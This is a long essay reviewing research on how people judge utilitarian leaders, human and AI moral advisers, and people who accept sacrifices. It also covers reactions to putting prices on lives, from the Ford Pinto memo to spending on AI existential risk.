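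Voters did not penalize the candidate who would share medicine or equipment with other countries, but they did not clearly favor that candidate either. Before adjustment, 60% chose the candidate who would share. After adjustment, the estimate was an even split, so the lead probably came from voters who already wanted to share. The candidate who accepted harm was well behind both before and after adjustment.

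Agreement therefore matters for leaders too, and the researchers' linear models roughly estimate how much. Utilitarian candidates did 32 percentage points better in the dilemmas about aid than in those about harm before adjustment, and 19 points better after it. Because voters were randomly assigned to one kind of dilemma, differences in age or education should have had little effect, so most of the drop must reflect voters' policy views. Bostyn and colleagues had suggested that policymakers who follow majority opinion would escape the trust penalty. Siding with the majority should help them, but the remaining 19 points suggest that a leader who endorses harm could still lose some support.

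### How solid the result is

The researchers had committed to analysing the votes with both a logistic model, which produced the adjusted figures in the table, and a linear model. The linear model estimated the utilitarian's share of the vote at 30% in the dilemmas about harm and 49% in those about aid, but this difference did not meet the strict significance threshold they had set in advance (*p* = 0.034).

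Everett and colleagues blame an overly complex model, and every simpler model they tried gave a clear result in the same direction. However, none of the simpler models accounted for the possibility that dilemmas differ in ways unrelated to harm or aid. With only five dilemmas, the experiment is better evidence of how people in many countries react to these five than of how they would react to a new one.

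About 26% of participants failed a comprehension question about the rating task, and about 47% failed one about what the elected person could do with the donation. The researchers excluded them, which left 17,591 people for the ratings and 12,638 for the vote. Adding the excluded voters back hardly changed the result.

In all 22 countries, utilitarian leaders did better against their opponents when they defended impartial aid than when they defended harm. The contrast in ratings was smallest in Israel, South Korea and China and largest in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Norway. So the trust penalty is not limited to paid American survey participants.

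It is less certain that participants were responding to the principles themselves. In the ventilator dilemma, the mayor who treats everyone alike refuses to abandon "our most vulnerable", while the utilitarian talks about doing good with the available resources. In the medicine dilemma, the utilitarian talks about all humans, while the opponent says that other countries "can produce their own treatments". Participants trusted the mayor who sounded kinder in both dilemmas. To separate the effect of kindness from that of principle, researchers would need to test a utilitarian mayor who speaks warmly of the patients who will go without a ventilator.

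The mayors were also anonymous, while voters know real politicians by their record. Still, the loss of trust extended beyond the disputed policy, since participants were judging whether to take the mayor's advice on other issues and the donation had nothing to do with the pandemic. Everett and colleagues conclude that politicians with no power over a dilemma might consider whether giving an opinion on it is worth the lost credibility.

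A later set of experiments supports the finding about aid. In *Vaccine Nationalism Counterintuitively Erodes Public Trust in Leaders* (2023), Colombatto, Everett and colleagues surveyed 4,215 adults in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, all of which had large vaccine surpluses. Participants trusted leaders who would share doses with other countries more than leaders who would keep them. This advantage might shrink if doses were scarce at home, because leaders would then be giving away something their own citizens need.

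### What the job requires

People expect different things of a friend and a public official, which may be why participants in the 2018 experiments sometimes judged impartial people better suited to political leadership. But that doesn't explain why a leader should give foreigners the same weight as citizens, since a government is usually supposed to serve its own people first. Participants in the pandemic experiment may have thought that a global emergency changed this, or that helping other countries would slow the virus everywhere. They may also have taken generosity to foreigners as a sign that a leader was unlikely to steal from UNICEF.

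People might also want a consequentialist in charge because they expect one to be competent. Everett and colleagues cite Rom, Weiss and Conway's finding that people see utilitarians as more competent, and before running their experiment they thought this might raise trust in utilitarian leaders. If it did, the gain was too small to make up for the mayors' willingness to accept harm. The result may also depend on how the experiment asked about trust, since someone could think a calculating mayor would run the hospitals well and still not expect the mayor to be honest about it.

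Military officers can't avoid decisions that lead to deaths, so people might accept calculation more readily from them. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants in both groups felt torn between counting lives and keeping to moral principles. Some went along with the robot because they agreed that fewer deaths were better. Others distrusted it, and one complained, "He only sees the end goal." The military setting evidently didn't lead everyone to accept calculation, though trusting an adviser is different from trusting a commander who gives orders.

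Everett and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for medical workers. People may want different principles from a doctor who has promised to put each patient first than from a hospital manager who has to divide beds among hundreds of patients. It is also unclear whether the results would hold for company executives, including those who run AI companies, because they make decisions that affect the public without holding public office.

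### Advisers, human and artificial

Myers and Everett (2025) studied trust in human advisers and in AI systems designed to help people with ethical decisions. Their paper, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, reports four experiments with 2,604 people in Britain.

In the first experiment, 1,008 participants read two dilemmas, each with a recommendation from a different adviser. Both advisers were human for some participants and AI systems for others. In one dilemma, a death was the means of saving more people, as when someone smothers a crying baby to save people in hiding. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room full of people to a room with one person. Utilitarian advisers said that thinking about "the greater good" was an important principle in ethics, and the others said the same of the rule against killing.

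Participants trusted the utilitarian adviser less than the other adviser when the death was a means of saving others, and more when it was a side effect. Similarly, 42% of participants favoured the sacrifice themselves when the death was a means, and 70% when it was a side effect. After the researchers controlled for agreement with the adviser, participants trusted the utilitarian less in both kinds of dilemma, although agreement influenced trust much more than the type of advice did.

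The penalty for side-effect cases is surprising because Everett and colleagues found no significant penalty in the switch case in 2016. In Bostyn and colleagues' similar story about gas in a hospital, partners who favoured the sacrifice did slightly better, even after allowing for agreement. The results may differ because Myers and Everett's advisers appealed to a general principle. A listener can approve of diverting the gas and still worry about what else an adviser might recommend for the greater good.

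The second experiment, with 1,030 participants, compared the dilemmas in which a death was a means to an end with everyday choices about whom to help. In one everyday choice, an engineer had planned to spend a week building houses for a charity but could instead keep her mother company, who was lonely and housebound after an operation. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less on both kinds of dilemma. But only 22% thought people should choose the impartial option, such as building the houses. After the researchers controlled for agreement with the advice, participants still trusted advisers less for recommending harm, but no longer for giving impartial advice.

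So impartiality raised trust in mayors but not in advisers. This may be due more to the kind of decision than to the speaker's role. The mayors were discussing what a country should do with its medicine, while the advisers were telling a daughter to leave her mother alone for a week. If so, people might trust an adviser on foreign aid more than a mayor who told residents to neglect their parents.

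### Consistency is not enough

Myers and Everett's last two experiments tested whether people distrust utilitarians because they seem unpredictable, as Turpin's research suggested. In the final experiment, 377 participants read about James, whose office contains a bomb. An armed man will call off the explosion only if James kills a randomly chosen colleague to save five others. In one variation James becomes Julie, and in another the office holds about 1,000 people instead of a handful.

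Participants compared four advisers. One always recommended the killing, and another always opposed it. A third opposed it when it would save five people but recommended it when it would save 1,000. The fourth changed its recommendation only when James was replaced by Julie, which has no bearing on whether the killing is right.

Participants trusted the adviser who always opposed the killing most and the one influenced by James's sex least, so people do dislike arbitrary changes of mind. But predictability can't be the whole explanation, because participants trusted the adviser who always recommended the killing much less than the one who always opposed it, even though both were equally consistent.

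Participants trusted the adviser who made an exception for 1,000 lives less than the one who never accepted the killing, even though they agreed with both about equally. They didn't trust the adviser who made the exception significantly more than the one who always recommended the killing. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to be trusted for ruling out harm in all but the most extreme cases, although participants saw all four advisers together, which may have made the one without exceptions stand out.

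### When the adviser is an AI

In both experiments that directly compared AI and human advisers, participants trusted the AI less even when it gave the same advice. Even participants who agreed with an AI thought they were less likely to agree with it next time.

Participants also expected AI systems to be utilitarian. They were more surprised when an AI recommended against the utilitarian option than when a human did, and in the experiment with the bomb, 49% picked the adviser who always recommended the killing as the one most likely to be an AI. This expectation may protect AI advisers a little. After controlling for agreement, Myers and Everett found that recommending harm reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers. They suggest that an AI could usefully raise options that people are reluctant to mention for fear of looking bad.

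The common assumption that AI systems are utilitarian may be wrong, however. For *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues gave 12 moral scenarios to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, and the answers varied with the context.

People may also view AI advice more favourably when the problems are more ordinary. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's replies to dilemmas from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist with the columnist's own. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's reply when they had to choose.

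### Following advice without trusting the adviser

An adviser can influence people who don't much trust it. Myers and Everett describe a 2023 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl in which ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge case changed how acceptable people found pushing one person to their death to save others. The advice had the same effect when the researchers attributed it to a human. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants read ChatGPT's advice on sacrificing one person to save five, some with an argument and some without. The advice swayed both groups, so people were not simply responding to good reasons.

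Advice to sacrifice someone seems to have less influence than advice not to. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) tested both kinds of advice on nine sacrificial dilemmas. Advice against the sacrifice reliably led more people to reject it, while utilitarian advice to make the sacrifice had little effect. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no meaningful difference.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a similar imbalance among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still moved towards the AI's recommendation, especially when it was deontological. They also preferred human advisers by a wider margin when the advice was utilitarian. That wider margin conflicts with Myers and Everett's British result, in which human advisers lost more trust than AI advisers for recommending harm, so it is unclear whether people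 are more tolerant of utilitarian advice from a machine than from a human.

Utilitarian advice could seem weak just because people who already favour a sacrifice have no need to change their minds. In another of his experiments, Wolff avoided this problem by asking participants to decide before giving them advice. In the sacrificial dilemmas, those who had chosen the sacrifice were especially likely to change their minds when an adviser opposed it.

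## Judging the choice right and the person bad

People can agree with a sacrifice and still be wary of whoever makes it. Suppose a neighbour finds your dog dying in agony after a car has hit it, and kills it at once with a spade. You may think this was the kindest thing to do and still not ask him to look after your next dog. You judge what he did by comparing it with what else he could have done, but you judge him by asking what sort of person could do it so readily and what he might do next.

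Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum (2013), in *When it takes a bad person to do the right thing*, asked participants in three studies to judge the act and the person separately. In the first, a lifeboat would sink unless someone threw a dying man overboard. Participants thought throwing him overboard was right, but thought worse of the character and motives of people who did it. In the other two, a hospital administrator bought equipment the hospital needed instead of funding an expensive operation that would have saved a child. Participants praised the decision but thought the administrator lacked empathy and good character.

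The agreement effect can't easily explain these results, because participants generally favoured the choice. They seem to have rated the person lower because of what the choice suggested about that person.

A larger project, *The pipeline project* (2016), found a similar split. Even when judging the two side by side, participants thought that a medical researcher who experiments on animals does more praiseworthy things than a pet groomer but is a worse person. Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues had independent laboratories repeat this study and nine others from one research group. Four of the ten findings failed at least one major test of replication, but this one passed all five. The main set of sites that repeated it had 3,247 participants, according to the *Online Supplements for the Pipeline Project*.

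People can also think better of a person while thinking worse of the act. In *Is it good to feel bad about littering?* (2023), Schwartz and Inbar asked 302 people about characters who commit everyday misdeeds, such as Sam, who often speeds. When participants were told that Sam believed speeding was wrong, they judged his speeding worse but his character better than when they knew nothing about his beliefs. A second study suggested that this was because participants thought someone like Sam would prefer not to want to speed.

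### Colder and more competent

In the dissertation *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, Rom (2017) examined what people infer about someone who accepts a sacrifice. It includes six experiments that Rom published with Weiss and Conway as *Judging those who judge*. In the first experiment, 100 Americans saw a photo of a student named Brad and his answers to three dilemmas. The dilemmas were whether to smother a crying baby to save villagers in hiding, whether to use a vaccine that would kill some patients and save many more, and whether a restaurant owner should reduce gang violence by serving peanuts to a gang leader with a deadly allergy. Brad either accepted the harm in all three or rejected it in all three.

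The second experiment added versions in which the harm achieved much less. Poisoning the gang leader would only reduce car theft, the deadly vaccine would only prevent colds, and smothering the baby would only spare the villagers from forced labour. Jin and Peng (2021), in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, ran a similar study with Chinese students. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, first for the person who rejected the harm and then for the one who accepted it.

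| Participants | Warmth | Competence | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Americans | 5.45 / 4.50 | 4.86 / 5.49 | 5.80 / 4.70 |
| Americans, harm saves more lives | 5.04 / 4.57 | 4.38 / 5.44 | 5.44 / 4.87 |
| Americans, harm achieves little | 5.62 / 3.26 | 4.97 / 4.72 | 6.16 / 3.45 |
| 120 German students | 4.40 / 2.75 | 3.23 / 3.91 | 5.24 / 3.07 |
| 210 Chinese students | 4.91 / 3.79 | 4.07 / 4.65 | 4.78 / 3.57 |

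Participants in all three countries saw people who accepted a life-saving sacrifice as colder and less moral but more competent, although the gaps in warmth and morality narrowly missed significance in the second row. When the killing achieved little, the advantage in competence disappeared and the gaps in warmth and morality became much larger.

To find out where these impressions came from, Rom asked another 121 Americans how far Brad had relied on feelings and on logic in the case of the crying baby. Participants thought he had relied less on feelings (by 2.9 points on a 7-point scale) and more on logic (by 3.2 points) when he accepted the killing than when he rejected it. Statistically, the difference in inferred feeling accounted for much of the gap in warmth, and the difference in inferred logic accounted for much of the gap in competence.

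Among the German students, inferred logic again accounted for the gap in competence, but the gap in warmth was harder to explain. Inferred feeling and inferred logic both seemed to contribute to it, though neither contribution was quite statistically significant. This kind of analysis also can't show which impression came first. Someone might have judged Brad cold and then concluded that he had ignored his feelings.

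Participants also inferred choices from personality, expecting Brad to reject harm when Rom described him as sensitive and to accept it when Rom described him as rational. But the feeling they inferred from someone's choice did not directly explain the gap in morality ratings. Rom suggests that people may also rate morality by how much someone seems to respect moral rules. If so, a consequentialist who showed more feeling might seem warmer without seeming much more moral.

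Competence could make up for coldness in some jobs. Rom told 107 German students about Michael, a motorcycle racer who could prevent a crash that would kill five others by shoving a falling rider into a tree, which would kill that rider. Michael either shoved him or refused. Students thought Michael would make a better paediatrician than hospital manager if he refused, and a better manager than paediatrician if he shoved the rider. Their average ratings of him as a hospital manager were higher if he shoved the rider (4.57 against 3.61), but this preference is less clear because the published averages don't all fit the study's own significance tests.

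### Should observers keep their distance?

People seem to infer that someone who throws a dying man overboard feels little for others, and so is more likely to mistreat them too. They conclude that they should keep their distance from that person, even if throwing the man overboard was right.

How much the act shows about someone's feelings depends on who else would have done it. Let *c* be the share of people who are cold, *p* the chance that a cold person would do it, and *q* the chance that a warm person would. Among those who do it, the share who are cold is

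*cp* / (*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*).

Suppose 20% of people are cold, and 90% of cold people would throw the man overboard. If 60% of warm people would too, 27% of those who do it are cold, only slightly more than in the population. If only 10% of warm people would, 69% of those who do it are cold. If no warm people would, everyone who does it is cold. These percentages don't depend on whether the act was right, so observers can draw the same conclusion about a person whether they admire the act or condemn it.

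Many people who think someone should throw the man overboard might be unable to do it themselves, so approval of the act doesn't show how many warm people would carry it out. In Bostyn and colleagues' experiment with mice, however, 84% of students chose to shock one mouse to spare five, so making that choice is very weak evidence of what a student is like.

Observers can also misread a choice that does reveal something about the person who made it. Rom points out that accepting a sacrifice shows only that a person's reasoning outweighed their feelings, not that the feelings were weak. Someone who is horrified at the thought of throwing a man overboard, but convinced that everyone will otherwise drown, makes the same choice as someone who feels nothing. People may therefore try to manage the impression they make by showing how hard the decision was.

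In *Moral character evaluation* (2020), Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum compare judging character to checking a car. Brake lights that flash when nobody has touched the pedal don't show that the car works. On this account, observers want to know whether a suitable moral thought came before the act. They may think better of someone who throws the man overboard if they believe that person was thinking of the other passengers' lives. This would let observers distinguish a reluctant rescuer from a callous one, but they have to guess the thought from the circumstances.

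A cold person won't necessarily mistreat others, though the inference has some intuitive appeal. *What do we evaluate when we evaluate moral character?* links moral character to the qualities people consider essential for social relationships, and a friend without sympathy would lack one of them. But sympathy isn't the only thing that makes people reliable. A surgeon who feels little during an operation may be scrupulous about keeping promises, and a tender-hearted friend may lie to avoid hurting you. Capraro and colleagues found no difference in how much money the two kinds of people returned. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* describes philosophers who doubt that most people have stable moral traits at all.

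Competence makes the prediction even harder because it makes someone more useful as an ally but more dangerous as an enemy. Its value therefore depends on how sure you are of their goodwill, which may be why seeming competent helped the mayors in the 22-country study so little.

Even if the prediction is sound, whether to keep your distance from someone depends on what you need from them. Passengers in a lifeboat might all want a captain who could throw someone overboard if the boat were sinking, as long as they didn't expect to be the one thrown. They might still not want the captain as a friend. Avoiding someone as a friend doesn't punish them for what they did or imply that they should have acted differently.

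Judging the choice right and the person bad seems hardest to accept when only a cold person could have done what everybody agrees was necessary. The survivors then owe their lives to the coldness that makes them wary of the rescuer, and they also have the strongest grounds for inferring that the rescuer is cold. Shunning the rescuer seems ungrateful and might discourage the next person from acting. The survivors could be less unfair by thanking and protecting the rescuer while still choosing other people as friends. But they would also have to be sure that nobody warmer could have done it, which people may assume too quickly when they have just watched someone do something dreadful.

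### Blameless wrongdoing and one thought too many

Philosophers have described the opposite combination, in which a good person does the wrong thing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined Clare, who can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She helps her child out of love. Like Juan, the husband in Railton's example, she does the wrong thing by a consequentialist standard, but losing that love might be worse overall. Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing.

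In the lifeboat case, someone without strong feelings against killing may do the right thing and still have worse motives than most people, if such feelings do more good than harm over a lifetime. A consequentialist can therefore agree with participants who approve of the act but think less of the person. But if people with weaker feelings against killing did more good over their lives, a consequentialist would have to say that they had the better motives.

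Bernard Williams raised a different worry in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), using the example of a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives, Williams says he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first reason would be enough. She has no complaint about what he did, but she has learned that his help depended on whether he thought morality permitted it.

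This resembles the envelope in Hoffman and colleagues' model, where Paul minds that Nora looked inside even though she then cooperated. But Williams's objection applies to people who follow rules as well as to consequentialists, since a husband who consults a rule before diving in to save his wife also has one thought too many. The objection therefore gives no general reason to prefer people who follow rules. It also applies best to people with a special claim on each other. Few patients would be hurt to learn that a hospital administrator had considered whether the rules allowed him to treat them first.

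Consequentialists can answer complaints about whom they praise and blame. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, argued that praising someone is itself an act, which can be more or less useful than what it praises. By this standard, although Clare did the wrong thing, it could be right to praise her to encourage parental love. It could also be right to withhold praise from the person who threw the dying man overboard, in case praise made others too willing to kill.

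The reply works better for blame than for distrust. I can decide to praise someone because praise will do good, but my belief that someone is safe to rely on has to rest on evidence about them, not on the good that believing it would do. The reply may even create a new reason for distrust, because people who know that someone gives praise for its effects can't take that praise as a sincere opinion.

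### Being proved right

Someone who has lost trust by defending a sacrifice may regain some of it if events prove them right. In Rom's second experiment, the person who accepted a harm that achieved little scored 2.71 points lower for morality than the person who rejected it, but the gap was only 0.57 when the harm saved more lives. Convincing people that a sacrifice was necessary could therefore make a large difference if they had previously thought it pointless.

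However, those participants knew from the start what the harm would achieve, and nobody had to win back their trust. Uhlmann and colleagues' results also suggest a limit to how much evidence of the benefit can help. Their participants thought less of the person who made the choice even though they already thought the choice was right. Further proof that the lifeboat would have sunk would not have changed what they disliked. It could even make them more wary, since someone who has sacrificed others and seen it work has more reason to do it again.

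Someone whose unpopular warning comes true has given good evidence of competence, and of honesty too if giving it hurt their own interests. People may then take that person's next warning more seriously. But a correct forecast doesn't show what the forecaster would be willing to do to other people to prevent the disaster. Someone distrusted for that reason would need different evidence, such as having kept a commitment to people when breaking it would have served the larger goal.

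## Reactions to putting a price on lives

Most of the sacrifices discussed so far set some people's lives against other people's, but hospitals, governments and companies also weigh lives against money, because they can't afford every measure that would make people a little safer. Viscusi (2000), in *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life*, points out that society can't avoid valuing life at least implicitly. A council that doesn't fix a dangerous junction has put a limit on what it will pay to prevent a death there. Residents may put up with this for years and still be appalled if the council publishes the figure.

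Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observed that people who are asked what their children or friendships are worth in money find the question offensive as well as difficult. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, compared three kinds of trade-off. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary things, such as money and house-cleaning. A taboo trade-off is between something sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred things, as when a surgeon has one liver and two dying patients. "Sacred" here means that a community treats the thing as too important to compare with ordinary goods, even if its members' choices imply otherwise.

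On this account, making the comparison is already a kind of betrayal. Someone who works out how much money he would take to drop a friend has shown that he is a poor friend, even if he turns the money down. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, Paul similarly objects that Nora opened the envelope at all.

Audiences differ in which trades they consider taboo. Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about buying and selling things such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. The students' average outrage at these exchanges was 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.68 for routine purchases. Conservatives, liberals and socialists all objected to them, but the libertarians, who numbered only 12, hardly minded.

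### The hospital administrator

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a dying five-year-old, or on better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the other, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. The table shows participants' average outrage at his decision.

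| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A life against money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One life against another | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants judged Robert less harshly for struggling visibly over a choice between two boys, but more harshly for struggling over a choice between a boy and money. Even when he saved Johnny, as participants wanted, outrage was about 3.4 if he thought for a long time, compared with 1.51, the lowest in the experiment, if he decided at once. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then spent the money on the hospital.

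The descriptions varied speed and difficulty together, so participants may have objected more to Robert being tempted than to him taking his time. They may also have worried about the next child. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a close call made people feel the decision could go the other way next time.

In real hospitals, better equipment and better doctors also save lives, so Robert's choice between Johnny and the budget was probably a choice between Johnny and other patients. Participants read about salaries and equipment, but the story didn't mention those patients.

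### Juries and companies that calculate

A company that puts a price on lives may have to defend that decision before a jury. American juries can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish reckless or malicious conduct. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether people would punish a car company more for having weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save.

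The study's 489 participants were all eligible for jury service, and each group read a different version of the case. In the main versions, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning its cars' electrical system for $40 million, or $4 million per life, but decided not to. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Viscusi later ran a follow-up with 206 people. The table gives the results reported in Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

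| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, the amount of the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, as the safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: analysed the costs but ignored the result | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: explained how such analyses had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

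The company that valued lives most highly, and followed the government's practice, received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million served as an anchor, which jurors started from and felt they had to exceed. If so, the size of the award is a poor measure of anger. The share of people who wanted to punish the company is a better measure, but it's unclear whether that share rose. The abstract of the original paper reports that analysis made punitive damages more frequent, but the 2015 account describes the frequency as unchanged in the $800,000 version. With 85% already in favour of punitive damages, the share had little room to rise.

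The company that made no analysis also "did not believe" the risk was significant, whereas a company that had made one knew that people would probably die. Participants may have been punishing the latter for knowing about the deaths rather than for putting a price on them. Jurors in a real case against General Motors (GM) over a fuel tank repeatedly said of the company, when interviewed, that "they knew". To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test reactions to a company that knew about the ten deaths and rejected the redesign without putting a value on them.

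Viscusi's study belonged to a heavily criticised programme of research on punitive damages. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, noted that the oil company Exxon largely paid for the programme and cited it while appealing a $5.3 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. His detailed objections concern related experiments, in which participants read short summaries that mostly favoured the victim and included little or nothing from the defence. Viscusi's participants also judged a brief written case, without witnesses or lawyers. Vidmar quotes another critic, Robert MacCoun, who thought the data "too modest" to justify taking punitive damages away from juries.

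Vidmar also argued that real juries seldom behave as the programme implied. Florida's courts awarded punitive damages about 23 times a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of those cases, fewer than two a year, concerned defective products. But these figures don't measure how a jury reacts when it sees a cost-benefit analysis.

### The Ford Pinto

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found Viscusi's result unsurprising after the outcry over the Pinto, a small car that Ford sold in the 1970s. MacCoun repeats a common account, much of which is wrong, that Ford used a cost-benefit analysis to decide against an $11 safety improvement to each Pinto.

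The memo itself is real. The magazine Mother Jones reprinted its arithmetic in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). Ford's analysts estimated that preventing fuel leaks would avert 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, so the benefits came to

180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 = $49.5 million.

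The improvement would cost $11 for each of 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, or

12.5 million × $11 = $137.5 million.

The cost was almost three times the benefit. With the other figures unchanged, the improvement would have been worth making if a life had been valued at more than about $690,000.

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the popular account of the Ford memo in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The Pinto became notorious for catching fire when hit from behind, but Ford prepared the memo for the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was considering a new rule about fuel leaks when cars roll over. The memo concerned American cars in general, according to a summary of Schwartz in Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’*, a page from a blog critical of lawsuits like those over the Pinto. Viscusi traces the $200,000 figure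 to the sums that courts awarded bereaved families, but Schwartz says it came from the regulator.

The lawsuit that made the car famous, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, arose from a crash in which a Pinto stalled on a freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. After a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, according to the appeal court's opinion in Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*. The punitive award was later cut to $3.5 million.

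Viscusi writes that the victims' lawyers used the memo in court to show Ford's disregard for life. According to Schwartz, however, the judge refused to admit it as evidence for punitive damages. The jury did hear about crash tests in which the fuel tank failed and about cheap ways to protect it. It also saw a different Ford document, which recommended delaying this protection for two years to save $20.9 million. So jurors had good evidence that Ford put savings ahead of safety, but their verdict doesn't show how they would have reacted to a price of $200,000 per life.

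The death toll was also in dispute. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) put it at 500 "by conservative estimates". The regulator's report the following year counted 26 deaths in Pinto fires, a figure that the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, later cited to show that a Jeep was worse. The lasting anger at the memo is still evidence of how people react to a price on life, and it is more revealing because people had to misunderstand the memo to be so angry at Ford. They apparently thought its table of deaths and dollars explained what kind of company would build such a car.

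### What a statistical life is worth

Economists don't arrive at a price by asking what a particular person's life is worth. They look at how much money people accept or give up for small changes in their risk of dying. Suppose that workers in a dangerous job earn an extra $910 a year for facing an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Among 10,000 such workers, one will die on average, and together they receive

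10,000 × $910 = $9.1 million.

In 2013, the US Department of Transportation adopted $9.1 million as the value of a statistical life. This is far higher than a typical court award for a death, which mainly replaces the income the victim's family has lost.

The difference can reverse a decision. In 1973 dollars, $9.1 million in 2013 dollars is about $1.7 million. At that value per life, the benefit of the improvement in Ford's memo would have been more than twice its cost. GM made a similar mistake in a 1973 analysis that valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth only $2.20 per new car. Using $7 million per life, Viscusi puts the benefit at $77 per car, compared with $8.59 to move the fuel tank.

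In 1999, a jury that had heard about GM's analysis awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet. One juror complained, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The engineer who wrote the analysis had added that a human life is "really beyond value, subjectively", but this didn't prevent the award.

Viscusi defends pricing lives on the grounds that people die when companies refuse to do it. In 2014, GM recalled cars with faulty ignition switches that the company had linked to 13 deaths. An internal investigation found that GM's culture discouraged frank talk about safety, and it found no sign that anyone had systematically compared costs and risks. Such a comparison would have valued the 13 lives at $118 million, or $9.1 million each, which is more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall. Viscusi thinks GM learned from earlier verdicts not to put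 such sums on paper, though he acknowledges that nobody has established the link.

The same argument applies to any fixed budget. If one safety measure saves a life for $1 million and another for $10 million, an agency that refuses to compare them may spend $10 million to save one person when it could have saved ten. This is a strong reason to compare costs, but it doesn't show that everyone who does so deserves trust. An agency that prices lives is deciding how to spend public money on public safety, whereas a carmaker may keep the money it doesn't spend on safety, so its customers have reason to wonder whether it set the price low to increase its profits.

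### Pricing the end of humanity

The economist Charles Jones applied the value of a statistical life to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's future. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

to each person. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year, which is about $86,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of that output.

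This assumes that the spending would remove the whole risk. If it removed only a fifth of the risk, it would be worth $1,000 a year per person, or a little over 1% of output. Jones's fuller model allows for uncertainty about how well the spending would work, and in most cases it supports spending at least 1% of national income a year. He counts only people alive today. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output in the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

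The simple way of pricing lives goes beyond the evidence, because wages for slightly dangerous jobs are weak evidence of what people would pay to avoid a risk a hundred times larger, and even weaker evidence of what they would pay to avoid a disaster that would also kill everyone's children.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted future people as well in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for about 10¹⁶ more lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives:

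10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive counted, the same reduction would be worth about 80 lives. Almost all the value in Bostrom's calculation therefore comes from people who don't yet exist.

The two calculations could provoke anger for different reasons, although this extrapolates from studies of hospitals and car companies. Jones weighs everyone's life against national income, which is a taboo trade-off. His conclusion that more should be spent on safety may not spare him, since participants held Robert's long deliberation against him even though he chose to save Johnny. A price also implies a limit on spending. If removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, people should accept the risk when removing it costs $200,000 each.

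People may also object that somebody else is creating the risk. Viscusi describes a survey in which shoppers would pay $1.04 extra for a bottle of insecticide that lowered their risk of poisoning by 5 in 10,000. When the researchers offered a discount on a bottle that raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it at any price. Someone who thinks of AI as a danger that companies are adding to the world may therefore reject the question of how much reducing it is worth, and ask who gave the companies permission to create it.

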